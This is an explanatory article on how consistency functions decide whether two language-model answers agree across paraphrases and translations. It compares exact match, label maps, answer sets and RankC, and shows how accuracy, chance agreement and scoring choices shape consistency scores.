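# Consistency functions: when two language-model answers count as the same

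## What a consistency function does

A consistency test asks a language model the same question in two forms, such as two English wordings or an English question and its German translation, and checks whether the answers agree. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model's answers depend on a question's meaning or on its phrasing. To run the test, a program needs a rule for deciding whether two answers agree, and that rule is the consistency function. It takes two responses and returns 1 if they count as the same and 0 if they don't, or in some versions a degree of sameness in between.

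In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Morocco. It answers "Marrakesh" when asked in English and "Marrakesch" when asked in German. Both answers are wrong, since the capital is Rabat, but the model is consistent because they name the same city.

Accuracy compares each answer with the truth, while consistency compares the answers with each other. A model that answered "Rabat" in English and "Marrakesch" in German would be more accurate but less consistent than the one in the example. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) includes an extreme case as a baseline: a program that always gives the most common answer for a given type of question, whatever its subject. It was 23.1% accurate and 100% consistent. On the same questions, BERT-large, a language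 model from 2018, was 48.1% accurate and 61.1% consistent.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent, at least where each question has a single right answer. For less accurate models, the accuracy score can hide a lot of inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the majority result across paraphrases was half a percentage point more accurate than the result on the original wording. Yet the original wording and the majority of paraphrases earned different marks on 16.5% of the questions, and 30.8% of the paraphrase sets contained more than one mark. Accuracy changed little because the model gained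 about as many questions through rewording as it lost.

Across all the models, accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5%, while up to 47% of paraphrase sets held conflicting results. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which are well behind current ones, so the effects may differ in size for those. On the factual questions, the study marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compares the marks. Two different wrong answers therefore count as agreement, so the answers themselves must disagree at least as often as the figures suggest.

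### The four steps

Ohmer and colleagues set the test out as a procedure for a model and a task of $n$ questions, $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

1. Put every question to the model and collect its responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
2. Have the same model rewrite every question in another sense, meaning another wording or another language. This gives $x_1^*, \dots, x_n^*$.
3. Put the rewritten questions to the model and collect its responses $r_1^*, \dots, r_n^*$.
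4. Apply the consistency function $f$ to each pair of responses and take the average:

$$C(R, R^*) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i, r_i^*)$$

Here $R$ and $R^*$ are the two lists of responses. If $f$ returns only 0 or 1, $C$ is the model's multisense consistency, the share of questions on which its answers agree across the two senses.

The consistency function is applied only at the last step, so changing it can change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. For example, we can score five invented pairs of answers with two different rules. The first, exact match, counts two answers as the same only if their strings are identical, usually after normalising case, spaces and punctuation. The second is the judgement of a person who reads both languages.

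| Question | English answer | German answer | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Morocco? | Marrakesh | Marrakesch | 0 | 1 |
| In what city does Siemens have its headquarters? | Munich | München | 0 | 1 |
| What is the atomic number of helium? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is a whale a fish? | no | nein | 0 | 1 |
| In what year was Friedrich Schiller born? | 1759 | 1795 | 0 | 0 |

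Exact match gives

$$C = \frac{0+0+1+0+0}{5} = 0.2$$

and the judgement of meaning gives

$$C = \frac{1+1+1+1+0}{5} = 0.8$$

The first and second calculations use the same model answers. Three of the four mismatches come from how German expresses the same answer, and only Schiller's birth year is a real disagreement. A reader who saw only the 20% might wrongly conclude that the model knows different things in different languages. The Moroccan pair earns full credit in the last column because the judge assesses whether the answers match, and they do.

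Which function suits a test depends on the task and on how the two senses differ. Exact match is reasonable when the model must pick "yes" or "no" and both questions are in English. If the second question is in German, the tester needs something else, such as a label map that puts "yes" and "ja" in one class, or an answer set that lists "Berlin", "Berlino" and "Berlijn" as names of one city. For free text, which is harder to compare, a tester can use an LLM judge, a language model that reads two answers and decides whether they mean the same. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* uses such a judge and sets $f$ to 1 if the judge finds the two answers semantically consistent and 0 otherwise.

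### Why "senses", and why the model writes them

The word comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 tried to explain why "a = b" can be more informative than "a = a" when a and b are the same object. For example, "the morning star is the evening star" was once a discovery in astronomy. If the meaning of a name were just the thing it stands for, that sentence would be no more informative than "the morning star is the morning star". Frege therefore separated the reference of an expression, here the planet Venus, from its sense, the way the expression presents that planet.

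In *Separating form and meaning*, which presents the first version of the method, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) turn this into a test. They add Wittgenstein's idea that people use language to describe the world and act in it, so the many forms a statement can take are all tied to the world. Their example is a colleague fluent in French and English, whom we expect to give the same answer in either language when asked whether a statement is true. If a language model's answer changes with the language, its understanding of the question seems to depend on the form.

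Both papers acknowledge that their borrowing from Frege is loose. For Frege, two expressions with the same reference may also share a sense, and a light rewording probably changes neither sense nor reference. In consistency testing, a sense is any form in which the model receives a question.

In Frege's example, a person who has never learned that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet may well give different answers about them, even if they understand both names correctly. A tester who supplies both versions of a question can't easily rule out a similar problem in a model, which may interpret the tester's German translation slightly differently from the English original. This is the main reason Ohmer and colleagues have the model write its own paraphrases and translations. If the model itself translated the English question into German, a different answer points to an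 inconsistency inside the model. The tester also needs no dataset in the second language, and because each evaluation generates new translations, they can't leak into the training data of later models.

However, the score mixes two abilities, translating a question and understanding it. A model that translates badly will answer a different question the second time, and $C$ will drop even if the model understands both questions. The 2023 paper acknowledges this, and the 2024 paper takes several precautions. For simple factual questions, the model translated only a template, such as "In what year was [writer] born?", so the researchers could check every translation by hand. They left out languages with little text on the web. They also dropped the paraphrases of one reading-comprehension benchmark, because the model sometimes answered the question instead of rewording it.

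Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases for all 13 models, instead of having each model write its own, and discarded any that failed two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Every model gets identical questions, which makes scores easier to compare, but researchers can no longer argue that the model being tested judged the questions equivalent.

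When the translations are flawless, disagreement beyond what random sampling explains is fairly good evidence that the model's answers depend on form. Agreement is weaker evidence that they don't, because a model may have learned the right answer separately in each language. Ohmer and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the consistency they found, since GPT-3.5, the model they tested, tended to be more consistent on the tasks it did well.

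### From equal strings to a general function

Scoring a language model by its agreement with itself across paraphrases goes back to Elazar and colleagues, although earlier work had looked at consistency in question answering. They tested models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word. Given "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___", a consistent model fills both gaps with the same network. The test set, ParaRel, has 328 such patterns, which experts curated by hand, for 38 relations such as "born in" and "works for". A relation with $n$ patterns gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare for every subject, and the consistency score is the percentage of pairs on which the predictions match.

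Comparing strings worked there because of two restrictions. The researchers let the models choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation, so a model could not complete the sentence with "tv". They also excluded relations with several right answers from the consistency score. A model that says Greece borders Albania in the first sentence and Bulgaria in the second hasn't contradicted itself, because Greece borders both.

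Their definition of consistency was wider than their measure. They defined predictions as consistent if they do not contradict each other, and noted in a footnote that a city and its country can both be given as one person's birthplace without contradiction. Their measure, however, required the same entity. The difference hardly matters when the candidates come from a fixed list, but it matters all the time with free text, where one answer may be "Paris" and the next "in France, in the capital". Fierro and Søgaard, in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), applied the paraphrase test to multilingual models and still counted identical predictions.

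Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, made the general step. They wrote the earlier measure for a set of answers $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}$ as

$$\mathrm{Cons}_{lex}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y_j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two strings are equal and 0 otherwise, and then put a general function in its place:

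$$\mathrm{Cons}_{sem}(Y) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j)$$

String equality is now one choice of $f$ among others, and the paper compares several automatic alternatives with human judgements. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. Order makes no difference for string equality, but it matters for a function that tests whether the second answer follows from the first. For example, "born in Paris" implies "born in France", but not the other way round, so the pair scores one half. With only two senses and an $f$ that ignores order, the formula reduces to $f(r, r^*)$, and its average over all questions is the $C$ of the four-step procedure.

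Raj and colleagues note a key limitation of this more general approach, which is that any error in $f$ becomes an error in the score. String equality is crude, but it is easy to see what it does. A learned judge of meaning makes its own mistakes, so a low score may reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's inconsistency.

The score also depends on how the comparisons are combined. Suppose three wordings produce the answers NBC, NBC and ABC. One pair in three agrees, so the all-pairs score is 1/3. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the share of the most common answer, which here is 2/3. A test that requires every answer to match would record a failure. A score of "67% consistent" is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring method, even when the reader knows $f$. The same paper also distinguishes agreement under paraphrase from factual consistency, by which it means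 agreement with the truth, and from faithfulness, by which it means agreement with a source document. "Self-consistency" often refers to a technique for improving a model's answers by sampling several lines of reasoning, not to a measure of this property.

### Uses

Raj and colleagues give a safety reason for measuring consistency. Testers can try only some of the wordings that users will type. If a model behaves differently under prompts that mean the same, good behaviour on the tested wordings is weak evidence of good behaviour on the rest. A similar worry applies to medical advice. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asks each of its questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times in identical form, compares every pair of answers for meaning (435 pairs per question) and averages the similarities. It then compares answers across five rewordings in a similar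 way. Its consistency function is graded, so two answers can count as partly the same.

Consistency functions can also compare answers to political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50.0%. Mistral said yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower the 82% to about 48%. The consistency score leaves refusals out and compares only the remaining answers. That choice is defensible, and it is part of the rule for what counts as the same, because a "yes" in German and a refusal in Romansh could just as well count as a disagreement.

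Researchers also look for methods that raise consistency, but they disagree about whether a higher score is always better. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes one line of work that treats medical correctness as independent of language, so that any divergence is an error, and another that wants answers to fit the setting in which a patient receives them. Some benchmarks of the first kind use Spanish physicians' answers as the standard in every language, without having asked physicians from other countries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives an everyday example. "Should I leave a tip after dining at a restaurant?" would typically get a yes in English and a no in Japanese, and both are good advice. A consistency function that returns 0 for this pair is correct,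 because the answers differ. The error is in assuming that the two questions were the same, which $f$ cannot check because it takes only the answers as input.

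## Exact match, label maps and lists of accepted names

A tester who uses exact match, a label map or an answer set decides in advance which strings count as the same. A program then looks them up, and no one judges what an answer means. These rules take little compute and are easy to check, since anyone who doubts a 0 can trace it to two particular strings. But the program also scores pairs the tester never thought of, sometimes wrongly.

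### Exact match

A computer treats "Yes", "yes" and "yes." as three different strings, so exact match nearly always starts with normalisation. Ohmer and colleagues convert every response to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation from both ends.

Exact match works well for yes/no questions in one language. One benchmark in a 2024 study is PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always have the same meaning. In one pair, the Tabaci River is a tributary of the Leurda in the first sentence, and the Leurda is a tributary of the Tabaci in the second. The original instruction is to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the two sentences have the same meaning. GPT-3.5 reworded the question as "Are the meanings of the following two sentences the same?" and kept the two permitted answers. A "yes" means the same thing under both instructions, so comparing strings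 is enough.

A paraphrase can also make exact match fail within one language by changing the answer words. COPA, another of the benchmarks, asks which of two alternatives is more plausible given a premise, and the model must answer "Alternative-1" or "Alternative-2". GPT-3.5's English paraphrase changed these to "Option-1" and "Option-2". Exact match would therefore give a 0 to every pair of properly formatted answers across the two English versions, even when the model made the same choice twice. The German translation kept "Alternative-1", so exact match would still work between the original English and the German.

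The result would be more misleading on XNLI because it would look plausible. The model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The German answer words are "Implikation", "Widerspruch" and "neutral". Only "neutral" is spelled the same in both languages, so exact match would find agreement only where both answers were "neutral", and a model that chose "neutral" more often would look more consistent.

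Too little normalisation leaves trivial differences in place. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the Swedish version of an addition question with the whole equation, "342 + 122 = 464", where the English answer would be "464". An English "1,249" and a German "1.249" are the same number with different thousands separators, and removing punctuation from the ends of the strings doesn't make them match. Even two copies of "München" that look identical on screen can differ, because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can represent "ü" as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate mark.

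Too much normalisation merges answers that differ. A program that strips all punctuation from the ends turns "-5" into "5" and turns the programming languages "C++" and "C#" both into "C". The possible errors depend on the task, so it helps to check a sample of the normalised answers before computing a score.

### Label maps

A label map assigns each response to a class and compares the classes. If $l(r)$ is the label of response $r$, the consistency function is

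$$f(r, r^*) = \mathbb{1}[l(r) = l(r^*)]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ works as before, but it compares labels instead of strings. Ohmer and colleagues use this rule for all four of their benchmarks. In their example, the model replies "The answer is 'yes'." in English and "Ja" in German:

| Step | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The answer is 'yes'. | Ja |
| Without extra words, normalised | yes | ja |
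| Label | 1 | 1 |

The labels are equal, so $f = 1$, whereas exact match would return 0 even after normalisation. Similar maps give the same label to "Alternative-1" and "Option-1" in the COPA paraphrase, and to "entailment" and "Implikation" in the XNLI translation.

Most of the difficulty is in the middle row of the table, where the program has to find the answer in a longer response. In their 2023 paper, Ohmer and colleagues accepted any response that matched or contained an expected answer, so "Yes, the sentences have the same meaning." counted as "yes". A function proposed a label for each of these longer responses, and the researchers checked every label by hand and corrected it if necessary.

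The manual check is important because short answer words turn up inside other words. A search for "no" also finds "know" and "cannot", so "I don't know" counts as a no. In Italian, it finds "hanno" ("have"), so the reply "Sì, le frasi hanno lo stesso significato" ("Yes, the sentences have the same meaning") contains both "sì" and "no". In Mandarin, a common way to say yes is 是 and the corresponding no is 不是, so a search for 是 also finds every 不是. The 2023 version of the XNLI task asked for "A", "B" or "C" and ignored capitalization, so a search for "A" would match almost any English sentence.

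Searching for whole words avoids finding "no" inside "know" and "hanno", but it doesn't solve the problem with "There is no difference in meaning", which contains the word "no" and means yes. For "Yes, there is no difference", the label depends on which word the program looks for first. It is safer to ask for a one-word answer, accept only responses that match an expected answer after normalisation, and read the others by hand. The 2024 study asked for one-word answers, and GPT-3.5 generally complied.

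#### Unusable responses

Some responses contain none of the expected answers. In the 2023 study, these were fewer than 1% of responses, and Ohmer and colleagues gave them all one extra label for invalid responses. Under the formula above, two invalid responses therefore count as agreement, even if one is a refusal and the other repeats the question. Because there were so few, this choice can't have changed the overall result by more than about a percentage point.

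How the tester counts unusable responses matters much more for a model that often refuses. Suppose a test has 100 questions, both responses are unusable on 20 of them, and the model's answers agree on 60 of the other 80. Consistency is 80% if two unusable responses count as agreement, 60% if they count as disagreement, and 75% (60/80) if the tester leaves them out.

The best way to treat refusals and other non-answers depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model refuses the same requests in every language should count two refusals as agreement. In a test of factual knowledge, two refusals don't show whether the model would have given the same fact. Separate labels for refusals, for "I don't know" and for unreadable output let the tester decide later what counts as agreement, and they can also show inconsistencies that a single "invalid" label would hide. When Ohmer and colleagues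 dropped the instruction to reply with a year only, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that it didn't know when a writer was born, and the writers differed between English and German.

### When the same label means different things

The map $l$ takes only the response as input. That is enough if each answer word means the same thing under both forms of the question, but rewording a question can change what an answer word means.

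Suppose that a paraphrase of the PAWS instruction asks whether the two sentences *differ* in meaning. A model that recognises the two river sentences as different should now answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase. The label map scores this as an inconsistency. A model that answers "yes" to everything, and so contradicts itself every time, gets a perfect score. The solution is a separate map for each sense:

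$$f(r, r^*) = \mathbb{1}[l(r) = l^*(r^*)]$$

Here $l^*$ is the map for the second form of the question, and it turns "yes" into "not the same".

If every question in the test has this fault, the tester will probably notice. With two labels and no unusable responses, agreements and disagreements simply trade places, so a model that is 90% consistent scores 10%. A few reversed questions are harder to spot. If 10% of the paraphrases reverse the question, the same model scores

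$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and the missing eight points look like ordinary inconsistency. The risk is greatest when a model rewrites each question separately. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 wrote one paraphrase of each benchmark's instruction and used it for every item, and native speakers checked it.

A paraphrase can also shift the meaning of a label without reversing it. In the original XNLI instruction, "entailment" means that the premise entails the hypothesis. In GPT-3.5's paraphrase, it means that the premise "supports" the hypothesis, which is a weaker requirement. A wet street supports the claim that it has rained but doesn't entail it, since someone may have washed the street. A model could correctly answer "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase. When Ohmer and colleagues changed only this instruction, GPT-3.5's answers agreed on 64.0% of the items.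 Some of the disagreement may come from the changed criterion. The inconsistency is still the model's, because it wrote the paraphrase, but it may reflect loose paraphrasing as much as answers that depend on form.

#### "Yes" in other languages

Negative questions cause a similar problem in translation. An English speaker who knows that whales are mammals will usually answer "no" to "Is a whale not a fish?", meaning that it isn't one. A Japanese speaker with the same belief would answer "hai", usually translated as "yes", to confirm the negative statement in the question. A map that puts "yes" and "hai" in one class would count the two speakers as disagreeing. Even in English, a bare "yes" to a negative question can be unclear.

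Some languages have a third word for contradicting a negative question, such as "doch" in German and "jo" in Swedish. A label map that lists only "ja" and "nein" (or "nej") would treat those answers as unusable. In about half of the world's languages, speakers typically answer a yes/no question by repeating its verb. The word for "yes" then changes with the question, so a fixed list of answer words isn't enough. For example, a Finnish speaker who hears "Tuletteko kaupungista?" ("Are you coming from town?") can reply "Tulemme" ("We are coming").

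Testers can avoid most of this by wording questions positively and telling the model which two words it may answer with. They should then check that the translated question is still worded positively, because the label map won't show whether the wording has become negative.

#### Option letters

A letter in a multiple-choice test has no meaning apart from the option beside it. Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark, includes the question of which number is an example of a five-bit binary number, with these options:

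| Letter | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1010 | 10010 |
| B | 12001 | 110101 |
| C | 10010 | 1010 |
| D | 110101 | 12001 |

The order on the right is invented for illustration. A model that picks 10010 both times answers "C" and then "A", and exact match returns 0. A model that answers "C" both times has picked 10010 and then 1010, and exact match returns 1. If a tester shuffles the options to find out whether a model favours certain positions, exact match would therefore give a higher score to a model that does. As with reversed questions, each version needs its own map, here from the letters to the text of the options.

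### Answer sets

A label map requires a short list of possible answers. Questions such as "In what city does Volvo have its headquarters?" don't have one, since the model could name any city. For these questions, Ohmer and colleagues compiled a set $A$ of accepted forms for each correct answer. The set for Berlin is {Berlin, Berlijn, Berlino}, which covers English, German, Swedish, Dutch and Italian. The set for Volvo is {Gothenburg, Göteborg, Gotemburgo, Gotenburg}. For questions about Olympic medallists, the sets include nicknames and full names, such as {Charlie Paddock, Charles Paddock, Charles William Paddock} for the winner of the men's 100 metres in 1920.

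These sets contain correct answers only, and Ohmer and colleagues also use them to mark accuracy. To compare two responses, they use a rule with two branches:

$$
f(r, r^*) =
\begin{cases}
\mathbb{1}[r \in A \text{ and } r^* \in A] & \text{if some answer set } A \text{ contains } r \text{ or } r^* \\
\mathbb{1}[r = r^*] & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

If either response appears in an answer set, the other must appear in the same set. If neither appears in any set, the rule falls back on exact match.

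| First response | Second response | What the rule finds | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Berlino | Both are in the Berlin set | 1 |
| Berlin | Hamburg | Only "Berlin" is in the Berlin set | 0 |
| Charlie Paddock | Charles Paddock | Both are in the Paddock set | 1 |
| Charlie Paddock | Paddock | The set doesn't list the bare surname | 0 |
| Marrakesh | Marrakesch | No set lists either, and the strings differ | 0 |

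The fourth row shows a gap in the list that the tester can fix by adding a surname. The last row is a more serious problem because Ohmer and colleagues use this pair to explain what consistency is, but their rule, as printed, scores it as inconsistent unless an answer set lists the city.

The rule can give arbitrary results in a test on capital cities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Morocco and wrongly answers "Algiers" in English and "Algier" in German. If the test also asks about Algeria, a careful answer set for that question lists both names, so the rule returns 1. If the model instead answers "Marrakesh" and "Marrakesch", the rule returns 0, because Marrakesh isn't the capital of any country and no answer set lists it. Yet in both cases the model made the same mistake in two languages. If a tester reads the rule more narrowly and consults only the answer set for the question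 at hand, Algiers and Algier also get 0.

The rule therefore undercounts agreement between incorrect names. The size of the error depends on the type of answer:

- Years, sums and atomic numbers look the same in all the languages of the study, so exact match handles wrong ones correctly. If a model twice gives 1795 as Schiller's birth year, it gets a 1.
- Athletes' names rarely change between languages that use the Latin alphabet. A wrong answer can still fail if the model uses a nickname once and the full name the next time, and no set lists that athlete.
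- City names often change, so the company questions are the most exposed.

For languages with different scripts the undercount would be much larger, because almost every wrong name would be spelled differently.

The direction of the error matters because consistent wrong answers are the most informative. Ohmer and colleagues point out that a model is much less likely to learn the same mistake separately in two languages than the same correct answer, since the training data would have to contain that mistake in both. A shared mistake is therefore better evidence that both answers come from one underlying representation. Ohmer and colleagues also split the results by whether the English answer was correct. The model was always less consistent on the questions it got wrong, and they concluded that it had probably learned many of its answers separately. An answer-set rule would produce some of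 this gap, at least on the company questions. But the same gap appears on the benchmarks, where label maps treat right and wrong answers alike, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the rule.

Answer sets can also count different answers as the same. The Olympic sets include every winner of a shared medal, so a set for the 2014 women's downhill gold would list both Tina Maze and Dominique Gisin. A model that named Maze in English and Gisin in German would score 1, although it named two people, because the set was built to check whether each answer is correct. Ohmer and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from these questions, so this can have affected only a few pairs.

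False agreement can also occur when one string names two things. "Monaco" is the usual Italian name for Munich, so a set for Munich that covers Italian should include it, but an English answer of "Monaco" almost certainly refers to the principality. Since the sets combine the names from all languages, the rule would count an English "Monaco" and a German "München" as the same city. A tester can prevent this by recording the language of each name.

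The most direct way to reduce the undercount is to list the name variants of every city the model mentions, not just the correct cities. Ohmer and colleagues published their full lists with their code, so another team could extend them and recompute the scores.

### RankC: comparing rankings

Spelling doesn't matter if the model doesn't have to write the answer. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) give the model a list of candidate answers for every question and translate the whole list into each language. For "Steve Jobs worked for __" the ten candidates are Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. A program ranks the candidates by the probability the model gives each one, does the same in the second language, and compares the two rankings. Because the lists are parallel,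 every candidate is already matched to its translation, including the wrong answers.

Their measure, RankC (ranking-based consistency), starts from the overlap between the top $j$ candidates in the two languages. If $c^1, c^2, \dots$ is the ranking in the first language and $c'^1, c'^2, \dots$ the ranking in the second, the overlap is

$$P@j = \frac{1}{j}\left|\{c^1, \dots, c^j\} \cap \{c'^1, \dots, c'^j\}\right|$$

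For a question with $N$ candidates, the score is a weighted average of these overlaps:

$$\text{consist}(q, q') = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and each is about 37% of the one before it, so the top of the ranking counts most. RankC for a pair of languages is the average of this score over all questions.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about the original language of *The Godfather*, with three candidate answers. The English ranking is Italian, English, Russian, while the Spanish ranking is italiano, ruso, inglés.

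| $j$ | Top $j$ in English | Top $j$ in Spanish | $P@j$ | $w_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | italiano | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | italiano, ruso | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Italian, English, Russian | italiano, ruso, inglés | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is $0.67 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 0.5 + 0.09 \times 1 = 0.88$. The film's original language is English, so the model's first choice is wrong in both languages, but RankC still counts it as a match. An earlier measure of overlap, which Qi and colleagues compare with theirs, divided the number of questions a model answered correctly in both languages by the number it answered correctly in at least one, so it leaves out the *Godfather* question. In a comparison on three models, the older measure missed seven language pairs that RankC rated as highly consistent, and in each of them the model was inaccurate in one of the languages. RankC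 missed three pairs that the older measure had found.

#### Reading a RankC score

A RankC score can be above zero even when the model's first choices differ, so it isn't a percentage of matching answers. If the Spanish ranking had been inglés, italiano, ruso, the first choices would have differed, but the score would still have been 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. With three candidates, the score can't fall below 0.21, because the full lists always overlap completely and any two pairs drawn from the three share at least one member.

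Qi and colleagues use questions with about ten candidates on average. They calculate that if two languages have the same top answer to every question, RankC is at least 63%, the weight of $P@1$. They therefore call two languages highly consistent if their score is around 63% or more. But a shared top answer also adds to the overlap at every later step. Including that raises the minimum to about 79% with ten candidates, so two languages that score 63% must have different top answers to some questions.

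The average score also limits how many questions the top answers can agree on. With ten candidates, a question scores between 0.79 and 1 if the top answers agree, and between almost 0 and 0.37 if they disagree. It reaches 0.37 when the two rankings differ only in the order of the first two candidates. An average of 63% therefore means that the top answers agree on somewhere between 42% and 80% of the questions. For the multilingual model BLOOM-3b, Qi and colleagues report an average of 25% across language pairs, so its top answers could agree on anywhere from none to about 31% of the questions.

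A model that ranks the right answer first in every language can also lose points, scoring as low as 79%, if it orders the nine wrong answers differently across languages. It isn't clear that this order reflects knowledge. When a model gives Apple a high probability as Steve Jobs's employer, there is little basis for ranking Alexandria above or below Berlin. The steep exponential weights limit the effect, but Qi and colleagues chose them over two gentler schemes they tried because the exponential weights made the most consistent language pairs stand out best in their charts. With weights that fall linearly to zero, the *Godfather* example scores 0.83 instead of 0.88.

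Researchers still use the measure. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* appeared in 2026, and *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* both define it with the same exponential weights. *Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models for Multilingual Inference* (2024) applies it to class labels in place of factual candidates. In a task with only two labels, the ranking contains no more information than the top answer, and RankC becomes a rescaled version of the label map's score:

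$$\text{RankC} = 0.27 + 0.73 \times C$$

A model whose labels agree on half of the items would score 63%. The share of matching labels is easier to understand for such a task.

#### What RankC leaves out

RankC needs the probabilities that the model gives to every candidate, so it can't score a model that returns only text. It also doesn't cover answers outside the list. A model might rank Apple first among the ten candidates in both languages but answer an open question with "Pixar" in one of them. Every candidate also needs a translation, so Qi and colleagues filtered two older datasets for questions with complete translations, which left 6,792 questions in 17 languages, or 3,070 in a version with 53 languages.

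The ranking also leaves out how confident the model is. A model that gives its first two candidates 51% and 49% in English, and 49% and 51% in Spanish, has hardly changed its probabilities, but it gets the same score as a model that goes from 99% and 1% to 1% and 99%. Qi and colleagues explain that they couldn't use the probabilities directly as weights because these differ between the two languages.

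There is some evidence that RankC measures more than matching strings. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM-3b to complete the English sentence about Steve Jobs with "Microsoft", then tested it in other languages. They compared the model's scores for Apple and Microsoft, scaled to add up to 1. After the edit, Microsoft's share was 0.81 in English. It was 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, which have high RankC scores with English, but only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek, which have low scores. The other five edits followed the same pattern. The researchers chose names that are written identically in all five languages, so spelling doesn't explain the difference. However, they made only six edits to one model, and two of the six were rewordings of others.

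Across language pairs in the 53-language data, RankC also had correlations of about 0.7 with the number of word pieces the two languages share in the model's vocabulary. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that facts pass between languages mainly through shared word pieces, and less through a language-independent representation. If they are right, much of a high RankC score for English and Spanish may come from their overlapping vocabularies.

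## How accuracy, chance and sampling affect a consistency score

Even if a consistency function judges every pair of answers correctly, the score can be hard to interpret. A model that gets most questions right will mostly give consistent answers, and so will a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything. A model can also give two different answers to the same question, because most models generate their words partly at random.

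### The limits that accuracy sets

Suppose that each question has one right answer, and that a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right in the first sense and a share $b$ in the second. Two answers that agree are either both right or both wrong, so every question that the model gets right in only one sense is a disagreement. There must be at least $|a-b|$ of those, which gives an upper limit:

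$$C \le 1 - |a - b|$$

For the lower limit, let $s$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in both senses. If $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 1, some of the right answers must fall on the same questions, so $s$ is at least $a + b - 1$. Two right answers always agree, and therefore

$$C \ge \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

With only two classes, such as "yes" and "no", two wrong answers must agree as well. The model is wrong in both senses on a share $1 - a - b + s$ of the questions, so

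$$C = s + (1 - a - b + s) = 1 - a - b + 2s$$

and the smallest possible $s$ gives $C \ge |a + b - 1|$.

A model with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$ can score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. If its errors in the two senses are independent, a two-class task gives

$$C = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

With more classes, the result would be between 0.48 and 0.56, depending on how often two wrong answers happen to match.

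Above every bar in their charts, Ohmer and colleagues mark the highest consistency score that the model's accuracies allow. GPT-3.5 was 75.6% accurate on PAWS in English and 64.3% accurate on its own German translation, so its consistency had to be between 39.9% and 88.7%. The actual score was 74.7%, well above the 57.3% that independent errors would have given. The difference in accuracy accounts for 11.3 of the 25.3 points of disagreement.

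When one accuracy is close to 100%, the limits on consistency are close together. On the addition questions, GPT-3.5 was 99.4% accurate in English and 45.2% accurate in German, so its consistency had to be between 44.6% and 45.8%. The measured 45.0% therefore adds almost no information beyond the accuracies, and Ohmer and colleagues left this task out of their main consistency results for that reason.

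The lower limit fails if questions have several right answers, because a model can then give two right answers that don't count as the same. The upper limit still holds, as long as any two answers that count as the same also get the same mark.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

A model that nearly always gives the same label will often agree with itself, even if its few other answers fall on different questions each time. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions in two senses and agrees with itself on 84. The table compares a model that says "yes" 90% of the time with one that says "yes" half the time.

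| | "Yes" 90% of the time | "Yes" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in both senses | 82 | 42 |
| "No" in both senses | 2 | 42 |
| Different answers | 16 | 16 |

The first model said "no" to ten questions in the first sense and repeated only two of those answers in the second. The second model repeated 42 of its 50, and both models score 84%.

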